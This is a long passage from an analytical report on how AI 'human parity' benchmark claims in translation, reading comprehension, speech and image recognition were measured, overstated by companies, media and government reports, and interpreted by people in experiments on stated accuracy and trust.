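Then they varied how much text the raters saw. Professional translators compared the human and machine versions and chose the one that better conveyed the meaning:

| What raters saw | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference on single sentences is not significant, so Microsoft's result held up there even with professional raters. On whole articles, the preference for the human translator is significant. Whole articles let raters see inconsistencies between sentences. In an article about a festival in Hong Kong, Microsoft's system translated the festival's name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next, while the human translator used the same name both times.

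The human lead was not overwhelming. When raters had a preference between the human and machine versions of an article, they chose the machine's about two times in five. A separate group of raters judged only how well the English read, and they preferred the human versions even one sentence at a time. Microsoft had asked its raters about meaning, so a translation could score well despite clumsy English.

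The test texts may also have helped the machine. Half of the Chinese articles were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. But Läubli and colleagues used only articles first written in Chinese and still found no significant preference on single sentences, which suggests that the origin of the texts does not explain the whole result. For *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Antonio Toral and colleagues examined the test dataset with a native speaker of each language and found problems with its quality.

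In response to such criticism, WMT's organizers used only original texts in their 2019 contest and showed raters the sentences of each article in order. Raters still saw one sentence at a time, and most were not professional translators. The contest produced three more claims: that a Facebook system was better than a human from English to German, that it equaled a human from English to Russian, and that it and several other systems equaled a human from German to English. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) had eight translators and six other bilingual people rank translations of the first 20 articles in each direction, with access to the full text.

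| Translators' preferences | Claim in 2019 | Human | Machine | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Machine better | 36.9% | 34.9% | No |
| English to Russian | Parity | 42.3% | 34.4% | Yes |
| German to English, contest's human entry | Parity | 46% and 57% | 34% and 35% | Yes |
| German to English, contest's answer key | None | 39% and 42% | 40% and 46% | No |

(For German to English, the two figures are for the two translators separately.)

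Toral's reassessment upheld only the English-to-German claim, and only as parity. For German to English, the result depended on which of WMT's two professional translations represented human performance. WMT used one as the reference and scored the other against it, alongside the machine translations. Toral's translators thought the scored translation was the better of the two. Its wording was very different from the reference, while the machine's was closer, so the human translation probably lost marks for that difference.

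Toral acknowledges that 14 raters and about 300 sentences per translation direction are a small sample. This matters most for the surviving claim of parity, because a larger study might have found a difference. He also asks whose opinion should count. The only non-translator who rated German-to-English translations preferred the machine's to the contest's human entry by 66% to 19%. One rater is weak evidence, but most users of machine translation are not translators either. A system that satisfies them may be ready for their purposes even if a publisher would be right to reject it.

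### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (2018) and its harder successor SuperGLUE (2019) each combine several English-language tasks into one score. SuperGLUE's ten tasks include deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. By 2023 people ranked 23rd on GLUE's public leaderboard and eighth on SuperGLUE's, where the leading systems beat them on six of the ten tasks.

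Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked into where SuperGLUE's human scores came from. ("NLU" is natural language understanding.) The systems answered every test question, but on most tasks people answered a sample, often of 100. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, that was 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%. With 100 questions, the 95% margin on the human score is

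1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.061

or about six points either way, which is more than the machine's lead.

Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on several others, and for some tasks nobody reported it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered the human scores. They also found that papers often left out who the workers were and what instructions or training they received. This matters because the people who set the word-meaning task deliberately withheld the dictionary senses that determined the right answers.

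Some of the official answers were wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. MultiRC, a reading task on which the best system beat people by 7.8 points, has an item about what changes the motion of an object. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anybody who understands the paragraph would be marked wrong on one of them.

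A system can sometimes do well on a language test by learning the habits of the people who wrote it. In several datasets used to test whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another, researchers found that programs could beat a simple guessing strategy without seeing the first sentence. Crowd workers who had to invent a contradiction often added a negative word, and the programs had learned to treat such words as a sign of contradiction. A person who takes the test without preparation has no chance to learn that pattern.

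Not all of these flaws favor machines. Using a random sample of 100 questions makes the human score less certain but is as likely to raise it as to lower it. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the "human" answer was a majority vote, usually of five workers, which is probably more accurate than one ordinary reader. Declerck and colleagues write that the evidence does not show machines to be superhuman, but that nobody can claim the opposite either without new experiments under fair conditions.

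### Real progress behind imperfect baselines

If a human baseline is too low, machines seem to catch up too early, but their improvement can still be real. There is good evidence that it was on SQuAD. Miller and colleagues used the original procedure to build four new tests from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, posts on the forum site Reddit and Amazon product reviews, and ran more than 100 systems on them. Each additional F1 point on the old test corresponded to 0.92 more points on the new Wikipedia questions and 1.36 more on the Amazon reviews. Years of competition on SQuAD had made systems better at finding answers in text generally.

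Machines later passed the more demanding human scores too. They overtook the majority-vote F1 on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019, ten months after the test came out, and the top entry on Stanford's ranking, from June 2021, is almost four points above that human score. On the original SQuAD, the best F1 in 2020 was 95.4%, slightly above that of Miller's practiced readers. Someone who believed the first claims about SQuAD was therefore perhaps two years early, judging by the test alone.

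Miller's team answered questions about Amazon reviews almost as well as questions about Wikipedia, with an F1 of 92.1%. XLNet, which had matched them on the original test, scored 81.7% on the reviews. A retailer using it to answer customers' questions from product reviews would have had a system about ten points worse than a careful reader.

### How researchers document baselines now

Many benchmark reports still give little information about the people models are compared with. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests with questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline. Of the 49 that did, 28 did not give the number of participants, only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. As the paper notes, these are gaps in documentation, and the studies themselves may have been careful.

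Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They reduced 960 questions from ten benchmarks to two options each. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 67% right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first group and six beat the second. An 80-millisecond glimpse is an unrealistic standard for human ability, but even among people with unlimited viewing time, those who saw the question first scored five points higher.

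The same experiment shows that a well-documented baseline can still be too low. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, the published human accuracy is 99%, but Kang's participants reached only 61% under the best conditions, where guessing would give 50%. They saw the pictures at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so many details may have been too small to see.

Some tests assume a single right answer to questions on which people disagree. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks about topics such as irony, morality and social situations. Participants' answers agreed with the official ones 69.7% of the time on average. On whether a remark was supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, less often than chance. The researchers deliberately chose subjective topics and had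 people use sliders instead of picking an option, so the average is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. But on tests like these, a machine could outscore people just by matching the judgments of whoever wrote the answer key.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed a stricter standard in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They would give a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system, and report what share of those adults the system outperforms. This would replace the single human score with a range and show whether the system had beaten a typical adult or nearly everyone. They add that anyone who plans to deploy a system still has to test it in the work it will do.

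## What companies, newspapers and governments said about the figures

The famous parity results usually came with conditions. Company writers, reporters and officials shortened the results when they repeated them, and left out some of the conditions. These accounts show what people wrote and when, but not whether readers believed it or whether anyone bought a system or changed a policy because of it. A collection of old headlines is also a poor guide to how common each wording was, because people are more likely to save and argue over the extreme ones.

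### The image result in two White House reports

Microsoft's researchers warned in 2015 that outscoring a person on ImageNet did not mean that machines saw better than people. Karlsson wrote in a critical 2024 essay, *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, that the mainstream and technology press nevertheless widely reported the result as the moment computers surpassed humans at image recognition. Microsoft was also imprecise in a 2017 post about reading software, which listed identifying images among the things its technology could already do "about as well as a person" without naming a test in that sentence.

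The US government published two reports on AI in the last months of the Obama administration. In the covering letter to the first, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), two senior science officials wrote that machines had surpassed humans at "certain specific tasks, such as some aspects of image recognition". They and three others signed the letter in the second, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016). Its version of the sentence left out the words "specific" and "some".

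The December report also gives error rates for a popular image recognition challenge. The human rate is 5% "according to one error measure", and the best AI result improved from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, a pace that surprised experts. The officials concluded that this progress "may enable" employers to automate various tasks that require making sense of images.

The phrase "according to one error measure" does qualify the claim, and a footnote identifies ImageNet and the metric, so a specialist could have worked out the rest. A reader without that background would not have learned that the systems had five guesses per picture or that the human figure came from one person. The systems picked labels from a fixed list of 1,000, but the footnote describes the challenge as asking for "an accurate description of what is depicted in each image".

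Allowing five guesses matters because most jobs call for one answer. The best system that Recht and colleagues later tested had a top-5 error close to the White House figure of 3.5%, but its first guess was wrong on 17% of the original pictures. Some of those wrong guesses named another object in the picture, so the 17% overstates the problem. Still, 3.5% was the wrong figure for an employer who needed one label per photograph.

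The fall from 26% to 3.5% supports the officials' conclusion better than the comparison with a person does. Recht's team found that gains on the old pictures carried over almost completely to new ones, so the methods really had improved at recognizing objects. It was reasonable to expect engineers to adapt them to some kinds of work, but the figures don't show which kinds, or how soon. To learn that, an employer would have had to try a system on the company's own pictures and find out what its mistakes cost.

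The officials allowed for this uncertainty with the word "may", but switched to "will" later in the same sentence, writing that the progress "will also enable new types of work and jobs". In the next sentence, they wrote that progress on other AI challenges "will drive similar economic changes".

The ImageNet figures in the passage illustrated the report's recommendations but probably added little support for them. The report recommends investment in AI research, better education and more help for workers who lose their jobs, and it describes most of these strategies as important with or without AI-driven automation. It cites other researchers' estimates of the share of jobs threatened over the next decade or two, which ranged from 9% to 47%. It also acknowledges that AI had not yet had a large effect on productivity growth.

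Officials also had warnings about readiness. According to the October report, a major challenge for AI safety is the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where unpredictable things happen. Eric Horvitz, who directed a Microsoft research laboratory, gave a Senate subcommittee much the same warning on November 30, 2016, six weeks after his company's speech announcement. His written testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described the recent gains in speech and image recognition in general terms.

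Horvitz also told the senators about machines that read handwritten addresses, which the US Postal Service had used since the 1990s with little publicity. By 2016 their successors were sorting more than 25 billion letters a year, at an estimated total saving of hundreds of millions of dollars. People who followed AI only through headline accuracy figures could easily have missed this system and might have underestimated what AI was already doing.

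### "Historic achievement"

The abstract of Microsoft's 2016 speech paper gives two error rates for professional transcribers, 5.9% on calls between strangers and 11.3% on calls between friends and relatives, and claims that the company's system matched them on both. The company's announcement, *Historic Achievement*, gives only the 5.9% and does not mention that both the professionals and the system made errors nearly twice as often when friends and relatives talked freely.

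The announcement begins with the broadest version of the claim, that the technology recognizes the words in a conversation "as well as a person does". It compares the technology with professional transcribers in the second sentence and names the test in the fourth. A section headed "Parity, not perfection" explains that the computer still makes mistakes, but the examples are mild, such as hearing "a" for "the".

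Harry Shum, the executive in charge of Microsoft's AI group, said the result would make Cortana, the company's voice assistant, more powerful, "making a truly intelligent assistant possible". That statement appears in the first half of the text, but the remaining difficulties with background noise, several speakers and varied voices appear only near the end, next to Shum's caution that it would take much longer for computers to understand what people mean.

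Some news outlets added little to the announcement. The opening of The News Minute's *Microsoft develops first human speech recognition system* follows it almost word for word. Others broadened the claim. Engadget's *Microsoft's speech recognition engine listens as well as a human* (2016) begins by saying that people who transcribe a conversation "all in one go" miss 5.9% of what they hear on average. The figure came from one company's professional transcribers working on one set of calls, and a second listener had checked the first one's work. Futurism's *Microsoft’s Speech Recognition Tech Is Officially as Accurate as Humans* uses "officially" in its headline, although no official body had ruled on the claim. Its text does note that professional transcribers are better at this than most people.

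The trade publication BigDATAwire was more careful than Microsoft. Its article *Microsoft Claims Speech Recognition ‘Parity’* (2016) attributes the claim to the company in its headline, puts "parity" in quotation marks and reports the 11.3% as well as the 5.9%.

Specialists were delighted, though some were nervous about the publicity. Under Mark Liberman's post on Language Log, Jochen Leidner suggested that the day was more memorable than Garry Kasparov's defeat by a chess computer, but added, "Don't oversell it, please". He feared a "speech recognition winter", a collapse in interest and funding like the one in AI in the 1970s. Another commenter pointed out that if researchers try many designs on the same test, one may do especially well by chance. Xuedong Huang, the Microsoft scientist who had announced parity, replied there that the underlying technology could also serve other tasks. He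 also said he hadn't believed they could reach parity that year.

Five days after the announcement, a blog post about the television series *Westworld* linked to this discussion. Its author wrote that machines could now "listen and speak as well as people", though only "on a limited level". Microsoft's system transcribed recordings but did not produce speech.

A year later, in its August 2017 post, Microsoft described the result more exactly, as parity on the Switchboard task, and acknowledged the lower human error rate that other researchers had since measured. It also listed noisy rooms, distant microphones and accented speech as unsolved problems. Yet the sentence about technology that worked "about as well as a person" dates from the same year and covers speech as well as images. A correction by one writer at a large company doesn't necessarily reach the others.

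### From a reading test to lost jobs

In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly beat the human score for exact match on SQuAD, a test that asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In the company's statement on Alizila, Alibaba's chief scientist for language, Luo Si, called this "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Microsoft announced AI that could read a document and answer questions about it "as well as a person".

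Both companies then discussed tasks that the test did not resemble. Microsoft wrote that such tools could help drivers find an answer in a dense car manual, and could spare doctors and lawyers the drudgery of searching long documents for medical findings or legal precedents. At the end of the post, Ming Zhou, a manager at its Beijing laboratory, said that people were still much better than machines at understanding the complexity and nuance of language.

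Within two weeks, the blogger Patrick Durusau objected in *For Some Definition of "Read" and "Answer"* (2018) that every SQuAD answer is a piece of text in the passage supplied with the question, whereas a lawyer first has to find the right passage and often has to combine several. Doctors and lawyers mostly read specialized documents, and in a later post that recalled its parity result on SQuAD, Microsoft acknowledged that such algorithms did not do as well on them.

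Luo Si of Alibaba had said that the technology could "be gradually applied" to customer service, museum tutorials and medical questions from patients, "decreasing the need for human input in an unprecedented way". WTKR's *Computers are getting better than humans at reading* (2018), a local station's copy of a CNN story, presented this as an acknowledgment that a significant number of workers would probably lose their jobs. Less need for human input can mean fewer workers, but Luo had been promoting future uses rather than conceding job losses, and the paraphrase left out "gradually".

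Other headlines put a number on the possible job losses. Newsweek's was "Robots can now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk", as recorded in *Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans*, an entry in Georgia Tech's list of press coverage. *Robots make history by defeating humans in a reading test*, Tracy's article in the Daily Dot, has the subheading "Millions of people are at risk of losing their jobs to machines." Neither company had given such a number in its announcement, and one can't be calculated from a SQuAD score.

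CNN also reported that Alibaba had already used computers to answer a large number of customer questions on Singles Day, its biggest shopping day. This was more relevant than the test score to whether the technology could do customer service. But the story doesn't include how many questions the computers answered correctly or how often a person had to step in.

Bloomberg's version, reprinted by Fortune as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), overstated the size of the test. It described a quiz of more than 100,000 questions, but that was the size of the whole collection, most of which the systems had used for training. The World Economic Forum (2018) gave a closer figure, 10,000. It said the machines had won only "by a whisker", then called the result a huge accomplishment with likely uses in automated customer service.

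Corrections appeared within days. Hack Education's *Week in Robots* (2018), a roundup dated January 20, lists the headline "No, machines can't read better than humans" a few lines below one about millions of customer service jobs. In a story that the Valley News reprinted, The Washington Post quoted researchers who doubted that machines of the time could tell a car "filled with gas" from one "filled with oranges". On January 30 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined the claim that computers were getting better than humans at reading and answered "They're not." It called the result an academic milestone rather than a practical one, and quoted one of SQuAD's creators, who had told The Verge that even elementary school reading exercises were harder.

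Not all the critics dismissed the technology. In a rebuttal linked from downes.ca, The Verge granted that software with only a surface understanding of text could still improve search engines and search long documents for lawyers and doctors, which is close to what Microsoft had promised. Some rebuttals used weak evidence. For TNW's *Reading robots aren't here to threaten your jobs*, the writer asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to recommend a book on deep learning, and it couldn't. That was a fair complaint about Alexa in 2018, but Alexa had not been tested on SQuAD.

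Later announcements could be more specific and still make bold claims. In March 2018 Microsoft published an announcement by Allison Linn, who had also written its speech and reading announcements. In the title, the company claimed a "historic milestone" and said its system matched human performance in translating news from Chinese to English. Readers who saw only the headline would have known the language pair, the direction and the type of text.

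### The 2015 image result in 2024

Nine years after Microsoft's image result, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* repeated the claim, stating that AI had surpassed human baselines on a handful of benchmarks, "such as image classification in 2015". Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the survey every year for an audience that includes policymakers, journalists and executives. The 2024 report also lists tasks on which AI still trailed people, including competition-level mathematics, where AI no longer trails in 2026.

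*Nature* covered Stanford University's 2024 report on AI under the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The finding was also reported in an article on a United Nations University site, the radio program Marketplace's *AI is surpassing humans in several areas, Stanford report says*, and Tech Newsday's *AI surpasses human benchmarks in most areas* (2024). John Bailey summarized the report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington policy institute, in *Six Takeaways from Stanford University’s 2024 Report on the State AI* (2024).

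| Source | Where AI had overtaken people |
|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, list of highlights | "several benchmarks, including some in image classification" |
| Stanford HAI, main text | "a handful of benchmarks, such as image classification in 2015" |
| Bailey | "certain tasks, including image classification" |
| United Nations University | "tasks such as image classification" |
| Marketplace | "areas like simple reading comprehension and image classification" |
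| *Nature*, headline | "basic tasks" |
| Tech Newsday, headline | "most areas" |

The most common change is from "benchmarks" to "tasks" or "areas". On the United Nations University's site, a correct statement that AI surpassed human performance on several benchmarks is followed in the next sentence by the example of "superhuman performance in tasks such as image classification". Omitting the year also matters, because it makes an old result look new.

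Stanford HAI's own wording made some of these changes easy. The heading above the first quotation in the table is "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all", which Bailey reused almost unchanged. Elsewhere the report states that AI has "surpass[ed] human capabilities across a range of tasks", just before the more careful sentence about a handful of benchmarks. The report's wording does not explain Tech Newsday's "most areas", which is a much broader claim than "handful".

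The institute had also published clear warnings. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, a member of the Index's steering committee, said that near-perfect benchmark scores did not mean that most AI tools worked the way people wanted. The 2024 report's directors wrote that AI could not reliably deal with facts or explain its conclusions, a passage that ICT&health's *All AI's powers* quotes at length. When Marketplace interviewed the report's editor, Nestor Maslej, he began by naming tasks on which machines had not caught up with humans. Stanford HAI's *AI Now Beats Humans at Some Basic Tasks, Report Finds* adds the word "some" to *Nature*'s headline.

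### The chart with a human line

The same report has a chart that puts nine benchmarks on one scale, with a horizontal line for the human baseline. The curves climb toward the line from 2012 onward and most of them cross it. To put such different tests together, the Stanford team calculated

chart value = 100 × best machine score that year / human score

so that a system level with people stands at 100%, and one at 105% has a score 5% higher than theirs.

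The height of a curve above the human baseline is hard to interpret. By 2017 the best top-5 error on ImageNet was 2.25%, against 5.1% for the human annotator. Dividing the accuracies, 97.75% by 94.9%, puts the machine at 103% of the human score, although it made fewer than half as many errors. On a test with questions about pictures, Parli gives 84.3% for the best system and about 80% for people, or 105%. The second curve would be higher, but that system got nearly 16 answers in 100 wrong, so somebody choosing a task to automate by the height of the curves would pick the less reliable system.

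The human line is also much less reliable than it looks. Dividing each test's results by its own human score makes one person's 5.1% error on ImageNet, a crowd worker's answers on SQuAD and a majority vote on SuperGLUE all appear as the same straight line at 100%. If the ImageNet organizers had published only their second annotator's 12.0% error, GoogLeNet's 6.8% error in 2014 would have appeared at about 106%, and machines would have crossed the human line at least a year earlier without being any more accurate.

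Crossing dates can also be wrong for simpler reasons. The report dates basic reading comprehension to 2017, but Microsoft and Alibaba submitted their winning SQuAD systems in January 2018. ImageNet and SuperGLUE, both on the chart, are also on the report's list of benchmarks the Stanford team had stopped tracking, largely because scores had stopped improving.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has tried rating AI on a scale of language ability instead of comparing it with a human baseline. Its experts describe each level of the scale and assign AI to one after reviewing benchmarks for about half of the field's roughly 40 types of task. They warn that a test may indicate a different level when its designers make it harder. The scale keeps some information about what a system can do at each stage, which a single percentage loses, but the reviewers still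 have to judge which test results belong to which level.

### Critics of the headlines

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied to *Nature* two weeks after its article, in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024). She put much of the blame for such headlines on the names of benchmarks. The name "reading comprehension" describes what a test's makers hoped to measure, so when a machine beats the human score, it seems natural to report that it comprehends text better than people do. In her view, beating people on a benchmark named after an ability does not mean that a machine has surpassed them at that ability.

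Mitchell gives several reasons why a system that scores well on a test may lack the ability the test is meant to measure. The test questions, or others very like them, may have been in the training data. The system may also rely on an accidental clue. One system classified photographs of skin lesions partly by whether a ruler was in the picture, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions beside a ruler. And a score that predicts how a person will do on other tasks may not predict the same for a machine. These reasons don't establish how well a particular system will do a particular job.

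Karlsson, whose essay also responded to *Nature*, traces the 2024 claim to the single annotator. He concedes that the Stanford report was technically correct that AI had beaten a human baseline on a benchmark, but thinks "AI beats humans" was an entirely predictable reading of a statement with so little context. This is a fair criticism of a document written for journalists, and the wording in the table supports it.

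Karlsson's own conclusion is too pessimistic. He takes the drop in accuracy on Recht's new pictures as proof that the systems were good only at the original ImageNet pictures. But systems that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, and Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to how Recht's team had chosen the new pictures. Karlsson also reports that a Google image service failed on all three pictures he tried, but he had picked them to fool it. A reader who concluded that image recognition didn't work would have been as badly prepared to judge a product in 2024 as one who believed it had been superhuman since 2015.

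By 2026, even publicity for AI research could include the critics' main point. In *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School announced a method for predicting a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks from a profile of its abilities. The announcement says that current benchmarks "only tell how an AI model performs on a specific test" and that the study resolves a long-running debate about whether AI can reason.

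## Experiments on how people interpret stated accuracy

To test how accuracy figures affect people, researchers have told some participants a machine's accuracy, withheld it from others and compared how the two groups used the machine. People follow a machine more often when told its accuracy is high, but the increase is smaller than the figure would justify, and they give more weight to results they see for themselves. They have more trouble predicting how a machine will do on a task they haven't seen it try.

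### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates. Participants read how someone had rated a date, guessed whether that person wanted a second meeting, saw a machine learning model's prediction and could then change their guess. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large earlier test. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the stated accuracy.

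In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), participants who read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% ended up agreeing with the system about 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for those given no figure. Participants who read 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure.

After 20 dates, all participants learned how well they had done and that the machine had been right on 80% of the dates. The machine's stated accuracy then mattered much less, explaining 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to its answer, down from 6.1% before this feedback. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

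In a second experiment, each of 757 people was told that the machine's accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the machine then got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. After a perfect score, people who had read the higher figure still followed the machine more. After a score of 55%, the stated figure had no detectable effect, although Yin and colleagues had predicted that it would. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, they widened the gap between the stated figures to 50% and 90%, and the effect reappeared even after a score of 55%, so poor performance weakened the stated figure's influence but did not remove it.

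Much of this response to observed accuracy is sensible. If a machine is right 90% of the time, it has less than a one in 10,000 chance of getting 11 or fewer of 20 cases right, so anyone who saw a score of 55% had good reason to doubt the 90% figure. But a score of 80% on 20 cases has a 95% margin of about 18 points either way, so it is compatible with a true accuracy of 70% or 90%. Participants still largely disregarded a much larger test after seeing those 20 cases. A hospital or an archive might be right to do the same if the 20 cases were its own, because the larger test may have used quite different material.

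### A figure of 50%

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each group had 80 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged 20 reviews each. Without help, they were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance, while the machine learning model was right 87% of the time. People who saw the model's answers scored 61.9%, and those who also read that it was about 87% accurate scored 74.6%. Stating the accuracy helped because people had been too reluctant to follow a model that was much better than they were, though they would have scored higher still by following it every time.

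The researchers then replaced the true figure with 70%, 60% or 50%. People followed the machine only slightly less as the number fell. Those who saw 50% still followed it significantly more than people who saw no figure, although a machine that is right half the time is no better than guessing between two answers. When the researchers added "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", trust fell by about 10% and was no longer significantly different from trust without a figure.

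Lai and Tan connect this to earlier research showing that people, including doctors, struggle to act on numbers. Any extra detail may also make a machine seem more credible. In the same study, highlighting random words in a review made people follow the machine more. In the speed-dating experiment, however, a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% did not increase trust. Those participants had to make their own guess first, and most people know something about dating, while few can spot a fake hotel review. A low accuracy figure may raise trust mainly when people have little else to base their judgment on, but neither study tested this.

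### Confidence scores and analogies

Many systems can also give a confidence score, an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be correct. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 workers and showed such a score beside every prediction. They varied whether the scores were high or low, whether the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and whether the machine got 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates right.

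They also asked participants how likely each prediction was to be correct, which shows how literally people took the stated accuracy. Some participants had a machine that was right on 55% of the first dates. Before they learned this, those who had read that its accuracy was 90% rated its predictions only 2.7 percentage points more likely to be correct than those who had read 60%. The 90% group also switched to the machine's answer 5.5 points more often.

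The table shows the effects after participants learned the machine's score on the first 20 dates. Each number is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| What differed | Belief that predictions were correct | Switching to the machine's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
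| High or low confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy, 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (may be zero) |
| Observed accuracy, 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy differed by 40 points and stated accuracy by 30, which slightly favors observed accuracy in the comparison but can't explain a fourfold difference in switching. A higher stated figure made people follow the machine more, but only if its observed accuracy was high.

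Confidence scores changed people's stated beliefs but not their behavior. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that participants used the score as a starting point when they had to give a probability of their own. Questionnaire answers about AI may therefore not predict whether people will use it.

If people respond weakly to accuracy figures because they don't understand them, a familiar comparison should help. To test this, He and colleagues asked 281 people to decide on ten loan applications with advice from a system. One group saw only the advice, another was also told that the system was 75% accurate, and a third was given both that figure and a comparison, such as the reliability of a five-day weather forecast. Neither the figure nor the comparison changed how often people followed the advice. The first two groups got 54% and 55% of the decisions right, and the third got 48%. Anyone who always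 followed the system would have got 70%.

It isn't clear that the comparisons improved understanding. Participants who knew the subject of their comparison well felt they understood the system better than those who didn't, and several had no idea how punctual French trains are. But the group as a whole reported no better understanding than the other two groups, and the researchers did not measure understanding objectively. A second study, which gave 248 people several comparisons each, also found no improvement in how people used the advice.

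The failure of the 75% figure fits the speed-dating results, in which only figures of 90% or more made a difference. He and colleagues suggest that people overestimated their own skill at judging loans. This is plausible because people working without advice got only 43% right in a pilot study, but the main study did not test this explanation.

### Inferring one ability from another

In all these experiments, the stated accuracy was for the task participants were doing. Someone who reads that a machine has matched people on a benchmark has to make a larger inference, from its performance on the benchmark to its performance in a job.

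Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 Mechanical Turk workers answer sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Those who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points on average and another person to beat them by 0.8. The researchers had chosen AI systems about as accurate as the people in each subject. Even after 16 rounds of feedback, participants rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

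Participants also expected an AI system's abilities in different subjects to be much more strongly correlated than a person's. People who saw a weak AI system's scores lowered their estimates in all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. They learned that it was better at some subjects than others, but not by how much. Abilities were actually correlated about as strongly in the AI systems as in the people, so these participants were overgeneralizing from one subject to another.

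*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied the same kind of inference for individual questions. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

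For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answered correctly did not change people's estimate of whether the other would be. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, did not affect what they expected on arithmetic. When two questions seemed related, people did generalize, sometimes wrongly. After seeing a model correctly answer a question about Hume's theory of morality, they were more confident that it could tell which of two acts was wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games. Hardly anyone who has read Hume would fail the second question, but Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, got the first right and the second wrong.

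People can also judge a machine too harshly by human standards. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, ran experiments on how people learn about AI from its performance, including in mathematics. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), participants assumed that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Someone who sees a system fail at a task people find easy may therefore reject it, even if it does well overall. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users lost trust after answers that seemed unlike what a person would say, even when other answers were equally unhelpful.

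These results partly conflict with Kelly's. When her participants found a set of questions hard, they lowered their estimate of another person's score but hardly changed their estimate of the AI's. People may think that a computer can look up trivia but has to work out mathematical problems as they would.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, found that people also rely on human standards when they predict an AI's choices on questions with no correct answer, such as how much risk to take with money. They paid people to predict what GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to the model's, and individuals tended to predict that the model would choose what they themselves preferred. People with more experience of such systems were no better at predicting.

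### Why a better system can do worse

If people choose where to use a system, its results depend on their choices as well as on its ability. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second is therefore at least as good as the first on every question. Suppose a user sees that the first model can do only arithmetic and gives it nothing else, but thinks the second is good at all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. The first model will answer every problem correctly, while the second will get only two-thirds right.

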